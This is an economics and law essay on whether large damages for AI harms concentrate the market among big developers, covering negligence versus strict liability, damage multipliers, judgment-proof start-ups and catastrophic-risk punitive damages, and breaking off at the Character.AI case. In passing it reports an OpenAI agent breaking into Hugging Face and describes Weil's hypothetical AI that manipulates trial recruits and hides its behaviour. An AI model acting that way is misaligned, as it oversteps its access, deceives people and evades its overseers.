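# How the size and structure of liability for AI harms affect market concentration among developers

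## The claim that large damages protect large developers

When an AI system harms someone, a court or regulator can make the company behind it pay. This obligation, called liability, compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful, because preventing a harm is often cheaper than paying for it. A common objection in AI policy is that large damages hurt small companies most, driving start-ups out and leaving the market to a few large companies that can afford to lose in court. On this view, a legislature that raises damages to improve safety also reduces competition.

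A developer is a company that trains an AI model or builds a product on one, and a deployer is a business that uses the model or product in its own service. An incumbent is a company already established in a market, and an entrant is one that has just joined or is considering it. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for a market's sales.

### How a developer comes to owe money

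Most American claims fall under tort law, the part of civil law that lets people sue over harm from careless or dangerous activities. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the usual argument for relying on tort law, which is that the prospect of a judgment or a costly settlement can push AI companies towards safer practices even if Congress has not set up a regulator.

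The most visible suits concern injury and death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four cases against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on top of a dozen earlier ones. One of the four concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father links his death to his conversations with ChatGPT. In December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the developer responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

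A developer may also face claims when someone else misuses its system. In November 2025 Anthropic, Claude's developer, revealed that hackers backed by a foreign state had used Claude to try to break into US government systems. Victims can seldom collect from such hackers, so the developer is the obvious defendant. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites the episode in asking who should pay when models go wrong. His main example is an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks autonomously) that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside wrongdoer involved. OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later.

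A developer can also be liable for statements its system generates. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities."

Privacy and copyright claims concern the material that goes into a model. A proposed class action of 13 October 2026, on behalf of a mother and her two children, challenges how OpenAI acquired children's data. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment to authors and publishers is the largest copyright settlement in history, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Behind the Curtain*.

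Governments can also demand penalties. Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over child safety, seeking both money and restrictions on ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026). Eight other states had filed similar suits in mid-October, and Florida had done so in June. European regulators can already fine companies that break certain disclosure and labelling rules in the EU's AI Act.

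Every defendant in these examples is among the world's largest AI developers, which is unsurprising because large developers have the most users to harm and the most money to pay damages. There is therefore very little direct evidence about how a large award affects a small AI developer, so much of the evidence has to come from other industries.

### Size and structure

People arguing about liability often conflate its size and its structure, which a legislature can set separately. Size is the amount a developer can expect to pay for a given harm. Structure is the rules that determine which company pays, what the victim must show, whether the amount is capped, and whether insurance covers it.

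The same harm can bankrupt a small developer or leave it with a manageable expense, depending on how liability is structured. Suppose an AI product has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and its developer has $20 million in the bank. If the developer must pay in full whenever the harm occurs, and has no insurance, a single occurrence would bankrupt it. If it must pay only when it was careless, a careful developer would owe only its legal bills and could survive. A cap of $10 million would also let the company survive, but would leave victims with nine-tenths of the loss. Full insurance would turn the risk into an annual bill of about $1 million (1% of $100 million) plus the insurer's costs and profit.

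Both the size and the structure of liability for AI harms are in dispute. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a central disagreement over whether to apply strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whatever care it took, or negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Responsibility can also fall on several parties at once: the model's maker, the cloud provider that runs it, the business that customised and deployed it, and the user who gave it the task. Courts can add punitive damages to compensation for the harm, depending on whether the company knew of a danger and sold the product anyway. The article notes that the companies most open about their products' risks therefore create the most evidence against themselves.

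### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²). A market of n equal firms scores 10,000/n, so five firms score 2,000 and six score about 1,667. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines, treats any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 points as significant.

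If four firms have market shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest firm closes after losing a lawsuit and its customers spread over the other three in proportion to their size, the shares become roughly 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, and the index rises to about 3,580.

The HHI squares each firm's market share, so it gives large firms most of the weight and barely reflects what happens to small ones. If a firm with 55% of a market takes over all the customers of a firm with 0.5%, the index rises by 2 × 55 × 0.5 = 55 points, well below what the Department of Justice considers significant. The index doesn't change at all if twenty start-ups never launch because their founders fear a lawsuit. Entry and exit therefore need to be counted separately. They also matter for prices, because an incumbent has reason to keep its prices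 down if it expects new rivals to appear when it raises them.

### The market in late 2026

The AI market has layers, and they differ a good deal in how concentrated they are.

Frontier models, the most capable ones available, are at the top. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) has the best recent figures on what businesses pay to use models inside their own software. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, the company that looks best in its figures.

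| Developer | Share in 2025 | Squared | Share in 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| Sum | 88% | 2,770 | 95% | 4,067 |

The remaining firms would add at most 144 points in 2025 and 25 in 2026, if a single company held the remainder. On these figures, market concentration was far above the 1,800-point threshold in 2025 and rose by well over a thousand points in a year.

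Data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, show a closer race. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. These adoption rates overlap and don't measure how much each customer spent. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both companies and already have a second supplier. SpaceXAI, a newer rival, was paid by 6.3% of businesses, up 2.2 percentage points in one month, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that will put pressure on prices. But he also credits SpaceXAI with an "immense compute advantage", so its rise is little evidence that a small company could do the same.

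Open-weight models are below the frontier, and their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Menlo Ventures, which calls these models open-source, estimates that they account for 19% of usage (up from 11% a year earlier) but only 4% of spending, so a concentration index based on revenue barely reflects them. A developer that gives its model away may also have many users who could be harmed but little income to pay them damages.

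The third layer is applications, or products built on a model. Menlo Ventures values this market at $77.3 billion, including $34 billion for coding tools and $25 billion for chatbots. The frontier developers are strong here too, and their own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, or about 70% of the coding category. The rest of that category still nearly tripled, to $10 billion. Who counts as the incumbent depends on the product. Companies founded around AI hold 96% of coding, while established software firms hold 91% of the market for AI in IT and 68% in human resources.

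Most small developers thus build applications or non-frontier models. Very few compete at the frontier, and liability is not the main reason.

### Causes of concentration other than law

The main reason is the cost of training. Menlo Ventures estimates that each dollar spent developing models in 2026 is generating $1.70 of revenue. With business spending on AI at $177 billion, that implies about $104 billion of development costs in a year. Anthropic's record copyright settlement is less than 1.5% of that, though this compares one company's settlement with the whole industry's development costs.

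Training is a fixed cost that a developer pays once, however many customers it has. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of serving one customer and q the number of customers, the average cost per customer is F/q + c. With F at $1 billion and c at $10, a developer with 100 million customers spends $20 on each, while a rival with 10 million customers and an equally good model spends $110. The larger developer can profit at a price that would ruin the smaller one.

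Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, built their analysis on this mechanism and concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. They also noted that data, computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, that a company with one model can make a second more cheaply than a newcomer could, and that the first firm in a market gains a lead. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, added that AI systems improve with use, which again favours the firm with the most users. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

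Those market shares are now out of date. OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023, and Anthropic has since overtaken it in business spending. The market stayed concentrated even as the leader changed, as one would expect if high fixed costs limit the number of firms without determining which firms they are. Damages probably don't explain the jump in the index between 2025 and 2026 either. Most of the big suits had not yet reached a jury, and the developer that gained the most share had paid the record settlement.

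Awards could still grow and increase concentration among application and open-weight developers, where entry is cheaper. But the claim that liability causes concentration needs evidence of an effect beyond that of training costs.

### The argument in four premises

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2025) argues that liability rules written specially for AI will concentrate the market in a few dominant companies. Large companies can absorb the cost of testing and audits and can afford legal teams and insurance, he argues, while start-ups, non-profits and smaller firms generally cannot. At an industry-sponsored roundtable in June 2026, founders said they feared that flawed regulation would leave the largest companies in control of the industry (Axios, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns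 that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies to enter their own customers' markets.

Much of this concerns the cost of complying with rules, which is a different thing from the size of damages. Lyons himself wants courts to apply ordinary negligence and discrimination law to AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which speaks for start-ups under the name "Little Tech", takes a similar line. Its complaint in a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* is about audits, impact assessments and compulsory disclosures, and it often prefers existing liability law as the alternative. So two prominent advocates for small developers object to special duties on AI companies far more than to paying for harm. The stronger claim, that large damages as such entrench incumbents, needs an argument of its own. It has four premises:

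1. Large damages burden small developers more than large ones.
2. Small developers therefore leave the market or never enter it.
3. The developers lost were worth having.
4. Having fewer developers does not improve safety enough to compensate.

The conclusion needs all four. What follows tests them against evidence from AI and from other industries, one feature of liability at a time.

Large damages do not necessarily burden small developers more than large ones. If two developers sell equally safe products and one has a tenth of the other's customers, it should cause about a tenth of the harm. Damages that match the harm would then take about the same share of revenue from both. The smaller developer is at a disadvantage only if something breaks that proportion, such as a single accident that causes more harm than the company's assets could cover, or a legal bill that is the same for a firm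 of ten people as for one of ten thousand.

A small developer facing a heavy liability burden has options other than leaving the market, which the second premise leaves out. It may buy insurance, or use a contract to pass part of the risk to the company whose model it builds on. It may also sell itself to a larger rival, which keeps the product available but still removes a competitor.

The third premise depends on which developers close. A company whose product does more harm than good should close, and liability that closes it has worked as it should. A closure is a real loss when the company was careful, or when customers lose a source of price competition. Kharazian found that the average price of using a model fell by 21% in one month of 2026, and he expects new entrants to speed the decline.

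Vipra and Korinek saw arguments for and against a concentrated market. Competitive pressure can lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a concentrated market might be more careful. It might also leave much of the economy dependent on one or two models, so that the same flaws appear everywhere at once, and give the makers of those models more influence over their regulators.

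## How large damages must be to deter carelessness

If a company had to pay every time its product caused harm, damages equal to the harm would be enough to make it careful. But many victims never collect. They may not realise that an AI system was involved, may lack proof, or may decide that suing would cost more than they could win. The standard economic answer is to raise damages in successful cases to make up for the harms that companies never pay for.

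### The basic calculation

Preventing every accident would usually cost too much, so economists look for the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and the harm that still occurs. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), an accident would cause a loss of 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if nobody takes care, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

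A company that pays for all the harm it causes bears the cost of both its precautions and the harm, so the choice that minimizes its own costs also minimizes society's. It takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no others, which economists call optimal deterrence.

Suppose an AI developer has enough money to pay any award. Its product has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a $5 million precaution would cut that chance to 2%. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $2 million, so the precaution prevents $8 million of expected harm for $5 million and is worth taking. A developer that always pays for the harm will take it.

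Suppose instead that the developer pays for only a quarter of the harms it causes. Its expected damages are $2.5 million without the precaution and $0.5 million with it. The precaution now saves the developer only $2 million, so it skips it. The remedy is to divide the harm by the share of cases in which the developer pays:

D = H / q

Here D is the damages, H is the harm, and q is the share of harms for which the developer pays. If H is $100 million and q is 1/4, damages should be $400 million. Expected damages are then $10 million without the precaution and $2 million with it. The developer takes the precaution because it reduces expected damages by $8 million.

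Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces the idea to Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century and to Jeremy Bentham, and credits its prominence in modern economics to Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, applied it to awards that exceed the victim's loss. They argued that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this reasoning, the extra $300 million in the example covers three other harms of the same size that the developer would never pay for.

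Polinsky and Shavell noted that existing law differs in also emphasising how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. Basing damages on wealth would make a large developer pay more than a small one for the same harm, even if both were equally likely to escape liability.

Damages of $250 million would have been enough in the example, since the precaution is then worth $5 million to the developer. But a court rarely knows what every possible precaution would have cost, and H/q gives the right incentive for all of them. Damages above H/q encourage developers to spend too much on precautions. At $600 million, the developer would spend up to $12 million to prevent $8 million of harm.

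Punitive damages may not work this well in practice. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi 1998) compared American states with and without them on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other risks, and found no evidence of a significant deterrent effect. Companies that sell nationwide may choose one level of safety for every state, which would hide an effect in a comparison between states. Or awards may be too erratic to guide behaviour, which is closer to Viscusi's own view.

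### Large and small developers

Damages equal to the harm take about the same share of revenue from equally safe developers of any size. Dividing those damages by q, the probability that the developer has to pay, doesn't change this. If a developer has n customers, each bringing in revenue r and expected harm h, its expected damages are q × (hn/q) = hn and its revenue is rn. Expected damages are therefore h/r of revenue, whatever the number of customers, so even a very large multiplier (1/q) doesn't by itself favour incumbents.

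This result holds only if each developer's multiplier matches its own q, and q may well rise with a developer's size. More people recognise a big company's product, and lawyers have more potential clients among its users. Craswell gives the example of a haulage company with one truck that leaks toxic chemicals. If the authorities catch that truck, they may inspect the whole fleet. Similarly, one lawsuit over a widely used model could lead other users to discover that it had harmed them.

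Suppose a large developer pays for half the harms it causes and a small one pays for a tenth. The table shows each developer's expected payment as a percentage of the harm it causes.

| Rule | Large developer (q = 1/2) | Small developer (q = 1/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Damages equal the harm | 50% | 10% |
| Damages are four times the harm | 200% | 40% |
| Damages are the harm divided by q | 100% | 100% |

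Any uniform multiplier would burden the large developer five times as heavily as the small one, relative to the harm each does. This is the opposite of what the entrenchment argument predicts. To treat the two equally, courts would have to charge the large developer twice the harm it does and the small one ten times, which the small developer might be unable to pay.

Large developers can also afford better lawyers, which lowers their q. Trout (2024) warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that companies may find "powerful legal teams" a less risky investment than safety. Court records don't show which effect is stronger. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom establish the facts.

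A better argument that large damages hurt small firms is that they increase risk. The formula assumes that a company cares only about its average payment. Craswell points out that for a risk-averse defendant without full insurance, a 25% chance of owing $20 million is more than four times as bad as a 25% chance of owing $5 million. Shareholders in public companies can largely ignore this risk because they can spread their money over many firms. A founder whose wealth is tied up in one start-up can't do that, and may give up on a product that a large company would launch.

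### Mistakes in court

The formula also assumes that q stays the same whether or not the developer was careful. But careful companies usually do better in court, especially under a negligence rule. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled a company that must decide how much risk to take before it knows where a court will draw the line. Let x be the riskiness of its conduct, L(x) the expected harm and F(x) the probability that a court finds it liable. At the socially best level of risk, x*, the company's incentive to take more risk is

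[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the probability of liability rise with risk. The first term is the familiar problem that a company which might escape liability has less reason to be careful. The second works the other way: a little more care reduces the chance of having to pay for the entire harm, including the part that would have happened anyway. If the second term is larger, the company is too cautious.

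A developer can overspend on precautions even without a damages multiplier. Suppose the developer in the running example would pay for 90% of harms if it skipped the precaution, but only 20% if it took it. With damages of $100 million, its expected payments are $9 million without the precaution and $0.4 million with it. The precaution saves the developer $8.6 million but prevents only $8 million of expected harm, so the developer would take it even if it cost $8.5 million. To correct this, damages would have to be about 7% less than the harm.

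Vague rules can therefore hurt companies even when damages are modest. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) found that more uncertainty harms companies when larger departures from the law are more likely to attract enforcement. An incumbent with years of experience in court probably knows better than an entrant what judges expect, so clearer standards of care may help entrants more than lower damages would.

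### Simpler rules than a multiplier for every case

A court could correct for this by calculating q separately for each defendant. Craswell shows that other methods can produce the same level of care, often with smaller awards. Suppose the developer pays for 50% of harms if it doesn't take the precaution and 10% if it does. The precaution prevents $8 million of harm, so it should be worth $8 million to the developer.

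| Rule | Award if careless | Award if careful | Value of precaution to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $100m | $100m | $4.8m |
| Harm divided by the developer's own q | $200m | $1,000m | $8.0m |
| Twice the harm for everyone | $200m | $200m | $9.6m |
| 1.67 times the harm for everyone | $167m | $167m | $8.0m |

Calculating q for each defendant means that a careful developer that loses owes five times as much as a careless one, because it loses so rarely. Its average payment is still lower, but Craswell notes that many people would find such awards unjust. A single multiplier of 1.67 gives the same incentive for care without this problem, and a legislature could set it once for everyone.

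Under the lower multiplier, a careful developer causes $2 million of expected harm but pays only about $0.33 million on average. This makes it easier for careful entrants to survive, but it also lets developers release products, or distribute them more widely, when the harm exceeds the benefit. Craswell concludes that separate multipliers are better when the amount of an activity matters as well as the care taken.

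A fixed fine is another option, and statutory damages work in a similar way.

In one of Craswell's examples, a precaution reduces the harm from a chemical leak from $6 million to $5 million and the chance of having to pay for it from 25% to 20%. If a single multiplier is used for everyone, the right one is two, which makes the award $12 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. The right fixed fine is $20 million. It must be larger than those awards because it stays the same when the harm falls.

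Legislatures can also adjust the standard of care, add or subtract a fixed sum, or limit the largest awards. Or they can reserve very high damages for conduct no careful company would engage in, such as reckless disregard for safety. In theory these damages could be set at any level, because careful companies never pay them. This design is promising for entrants, provided courts don't mistake bad luck for recklessness.

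Another option is to raise q. If every victim in the running example could trace the harm and collect, damages of $100 million would deter carelessness as well as $400 million does when q is 1/4, though better enforcement costs money. Larger damages may also raise q by attracting more lawsuits, which is why Hylton and Miceli (2002) conclude in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* that the simple multiplier doesn't carry over to civil cases. If quadrupling damages also doubled q from 1/4 to 1/2, the developer would pay twice the harm it caused.

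### Benefits that go to other people

Making developers pay for all the harm they cause can lead them to withdraw products whose benefits exceed their costs, if the developers receive only part of those benefits. Suppose the careful developer, which now pays for every harm, earns $6 million before safety costs and damages. The precaution costs $5 million and expected damages are $2 million, so the developer would lose $1 million and withdraws the product. If the product also gave $4 million of benefits to people who don't pay for it, society would lose $10 million of benefits to save $7 million of costs. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) cites such wider benefits as a reason to keep developers' insurance premiums affordable.

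This problem is probably worst for open-weight developers, who give away much of the value they create. Cutting damages would help them stay in business but give them less reason to be careful. If damages were cut to $50 million, the precaution would be worth only $4 million to the developer, so the developer would skip it. A subsidy for the product's wider benefits would avoid this, though a government would have to estimate those benefits.

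### Catastrophes too large to pay for

Dividing the harm by q doesn't help when q is close to zero. A developer whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. To address this, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took.

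In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and punitive damages would reflect the danger that a more capable system might have concealed its behaviour until it could do far more harm.

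A jury would set the amount by multiplying the harm from each possible catastrophe by its probability. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil supposes that a system had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, a figure that US regulators use, the expected harm from the first risk is $1 billion. The expected harm from the second is $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people alive today.

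Few developers could pay that in one case. Weil puts the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion, while *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could cover most or all of a $20 billion award. Weil would therefore spread the amount over many smaller cases, or "warning shots". With 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for a catastrophe 1,000 times the insurable limit. A million deaths at $10 million each would cost $10 trillion, which is 1,000 times $10 billion. By the same arithmetic, accounting for human extinction would take eight million warning shots. Weil accepts that if warning shots are rare, governments may instead have to approve AI systems before release.

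Trout's main objection is that courts can't estimate these risks reliably. They would improvise figures that varied widely from case to case, which would give developers little guidance on what to fix. For example, if a jury believed an expert who put the chance of extinction at one in ten million, the $80 billion figure above would fall to $8 billion.

Weil replies that juries only need to be accurate on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Errors cancel out as long as juries aren't biased in one direction. Juries would also only have to estimate the risk that the developer should have recognised when it released the system, not the overall chance that AI causes extinction. The way the system failed is evidence about that risk.

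The reply works best for a large developer that can absorb an unusually high award. A start-up may face only one such case, so an unpredictable award would worry it more than a predictable one with the same average. Juries may also be biased, because seeing one accident can make a worse one seem more likely than it was. Weil himself warns against inferring too much from the failure.

The proposal also faces legal obstacles, because punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness and the US Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this, and would base punitive damages on how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the chance of catastrophe. Trout would instead have developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on experts'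 estimates of the risk. The fee would replace an unpredictable award with a known cost, but setting it also requires estimating the chance of events that have never happened.

The punitive damages Weil proposes would fall mainly on frontier developers, whose systems are the most likely to cause a catastrophe. A start-up that builds a customer-service tool adds little to that risk and should owe little, unless courts also hold it responsible for the model the tool runs on.

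## Developers that cannot pay what they owe

Raising damages changes a company's behaviour only if the company has the money to pay them. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay in full. A court can order it to pay $100 million, but its victims will collect only what it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set out the standard model of how such a company behaves, and the results cast doubt on the claim that large damages protect large developers.

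### What a company with $20 million can lose

In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability exactly like one that leads to $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. If D is the damages and A is a company's assets, its loss is the smaller of the two:

loss = min(D, A)

The AI product described earlier has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a $5 million precaution cuts the chance to 2%. If every harm now leads to liability, the developer's decision to take the precaution depends only on its assets. A developer with $200 million takes the precaution because it saves $8 million in expected damages. A developer with $20 million expects to lose $2 million a year without the precaution and $0.4 million with it. The precaution saves it only $1.6 million, so it takes the risk.

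Tripling damages to $300 million doubles the value of the precaution from $8 million to $16 million for the developer with $200 million, but makes no difference to the developer with $20 million. Higher damages therefore increase the pressure only on the developer that was already careful.

A developer doesn't need $100 million to behave well, however. When damages exceed its assets, the precaution is worth 0.08 × A to it, so it takes the precaution if

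0.08 × A ≥ $5 million, or A ≥ $62.5 million

More generally, a developer needs assets of at least c/Δp before it will take a precaution that costs c and lowers the chance of harm by Δp. Developers with far fewer assets will therefore still take cheap precautions. If the precaution cost $1 million, a developer with $12.5 million would take it.

The threshold rises when victims seldom collect. If the developer paid for only a quarter of harms, it would need $250 million in assets before the precaution was worthwhile. The standard correction is to raise damages, here to $400 million. That would give a developer with $400 million a reason to take the precaution, but it would not change the incentives of one with $20 million.

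Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so the precaution removes the whole 10% risk of losing its assets, and the threshold falls to $50 million. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that Shavell treats care as effort rather than money. A developer that spends $5 million on a precaution has $5 million less to lose afterwards. In the example, this lowers the strict liability threshold slightly, to $61.25 million, but does not change the negligence threshold.

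### How large damages can favour small developers

The two developers end up with very different costs for the same product:

| | Developer with $200m | Developer with $20m |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | $5m | None |
| Expected harm | $2m | $10m |
| Expected damages paid | $2m | $2m |
| Total cost to the developer | $7m | $2m |
| Expected harm left with victims | None | $8m |

The careless developer has a cost advantage of $5 million a year and can use it to charge lower prices. This is the main challenge to the first premise of the entrenchment argument, that large damages burden small developers more than large ones. Before any accident, the small developer bears less of the cost of the risk it creates than the large one does, because the small developer's victims bear the rest. A single accident would still bankrupt the small developer and not the large one.

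The same advantage can attract companies that shouldn't enter. Suppose the product would earn $3 million a year before safety costs and damages. The developer with $200 million would lose $4 million, so it stays out. The developer with $20 million expects to make $1 million, so it launches the product despite the $10 million of expected harm. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

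Insurance would remove the advantage, but the small developer has little reason to buy it, because four-fifths of the premium on a $100 million policy would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear.

The comparison assumes that the two products have the same risk and the same number of customers. If the small developer had a tenth of the customers and could still cause a $100 million accident, its $2 million would be more per customer than the large developer's $7 million. So the advantage belongs to companies with few assets for the number of people they serve. These are common in software, where a company can reach millions of users without owning much. The advantage also disappears for harms that the company could afford to pay for.

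### Evidence from hazardous industries

If limited assets are an advantage, small companies should become more common in dangerous lines of work when liability rises. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern in the United States. They focused on hazards such as workplace exposure to toxic substances, where disease appears many years later and the damages are very large. A large manufacturer has a strong incentive to hand such work to a separate small company, and the delay gives that company time to close or pay out its money before anyone sues.

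Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, to explain why small firms entered markets across the economy between 1967 and 1980. They found more small firms entering hazardous industries, where courts had made it easier in the early 1970s to recover damages for harm. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations by about 20%.

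That is a large effect, but the method can't show why any particular company was founded. The federal agencies for workplace safety and the environment also date from 1970, and new regulation could have changed who did hazardous work. Later evidence is less clear. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared pollution releases across American states that introduced strict liability for polluters at different times. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases once the analysis accounted for the possibility that states with worse pollution were more likely to adopt it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown.

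The two studies agree more on where risk goes than on how many companies there are. Even if Ringleb and Wiggins are right about the number of companies, one created to take over a single dangerous step of a larger firm's production isn't much of a competitor to that firm, so the number can rise without giving customers more choice.

Risk can also move through the sale of existing assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied American oil and gas wells, which their owners must eventually plug, or seal, to prevent leaks. Suppose an old well will earn another $50,000 and then cost $100,000 to plug. The well is worth minus $50,000 to an owner that will have to pay for the plugging, but $50,000 to a company that expects to be bankrupt by then. Both can gain if the owner sells the well to that company, even though the well is no more productive after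 the sale.

The data fit this explanation. Wells with low revenue were sold especially often and were especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. In later years the sold wells produced about as much as similar unsold wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them. Some buyers may run old wells more cheaply, which would be a good reason for a sale but wouldn't explain why they were less likely to plug them. The United States has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells, and states such as Texas make operators post a bond because owners may leave wells unplugged.

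### How AI developers could do the same

A large AI developer could also avoid paying for all the harm a risky product causes by putting the product into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. Shareholders, including parent companies, don't normally have to pay a company's debts. If the subsidiary had $20 million and caused $100 million of harm, the parent could lose the $20 million and keep everything else. Courts can hold the parent liable in cases of abuse, such as when a subsidiary was created to defraud its creditors, but they rarely do. Large developers also have better corporate lawyers than small ones to set up this kind of arrangement.

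A developer could also spin out a risky project into an independent company, or supply its model to small deployers that sell the riskiest applications under their own names. Both arrangements resemble the divestiture that Ringleb and Wiggins described, and their success depends on whether victims can still sue the company that made the model.

The problem is most acute with open release, because a small group can publish a model even if it has almost no assets for a court to seize. If the group goes bankrupt, anyone who has copied the model can still use it. But some developers of open-weight models are very large companies, so this argument applies only to developers with few assets.

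Many harms from AI come to light sooner than harms from toxic exposure. A parent who finds a child's conversations with a chatbot may be able to sue within months, long before the developer could dissolve. Harm from stolen data or a dangerous model passed from user to user could take much longer to trace. There is no equivalent of the oil-well data to show how often AI developers arrange their affairs to avoid liability. The history of the oil and chemical industries is a reason to expect that behavior, but it isn't evidence that it is common among AI developers.

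### Founders have more to lose than their cash

The model may understate how careful a small developer would be. A start-up with $20 million in the bank may be worth much more than $20 million, because investors expect it to grow. A ruinous judgment would cost its owners that future value as well. If V is the value they would lose beyond the company's current assets, they take the precaution when

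0.08 × (A + V) ≥ $5 million

With A at $20 million, V has to be at least $42.5 million, a condition that a promising start-up can easily meet. Its founders may care more about losing the company than the formula suggests, because it is most of what they own. Founders' risk aversion therefore weakens the judgment-proof argument, although it makes the entrenchment argument more plausible.

Founders can also face claims against their own property. The first big suit against Character.AI, a platform for talking to chatbots with invented personalities, named its two founders as defendants, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive personally liable, with penalties that could run into billions of dollars. Customers also give developers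 some reason to avoid harm, since a product known to hurt its users is hard to sell.

But V is high only while the company is doing well. A start-up with three months of cash left has little future value to protect, and skipping the precaution may keep it open until the next funding round. Venture capital funds make their money on a few companies and expect most to fail, so they may prefer growth to safety even at a promising one. Founders may also underestimate the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists overconfidence among the biases to expect in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, along with a race for market share that may determine whether a company survives.

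The fear of losing the company is therefore most useful in start-ups that are already succeeding. Character.AI was one of them in 2023.

### Character.AI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Her claims included negligence and strict product liability. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology two months earlier in a deal that newspapers valued at $2.7 billion. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, so the case could go ahead.

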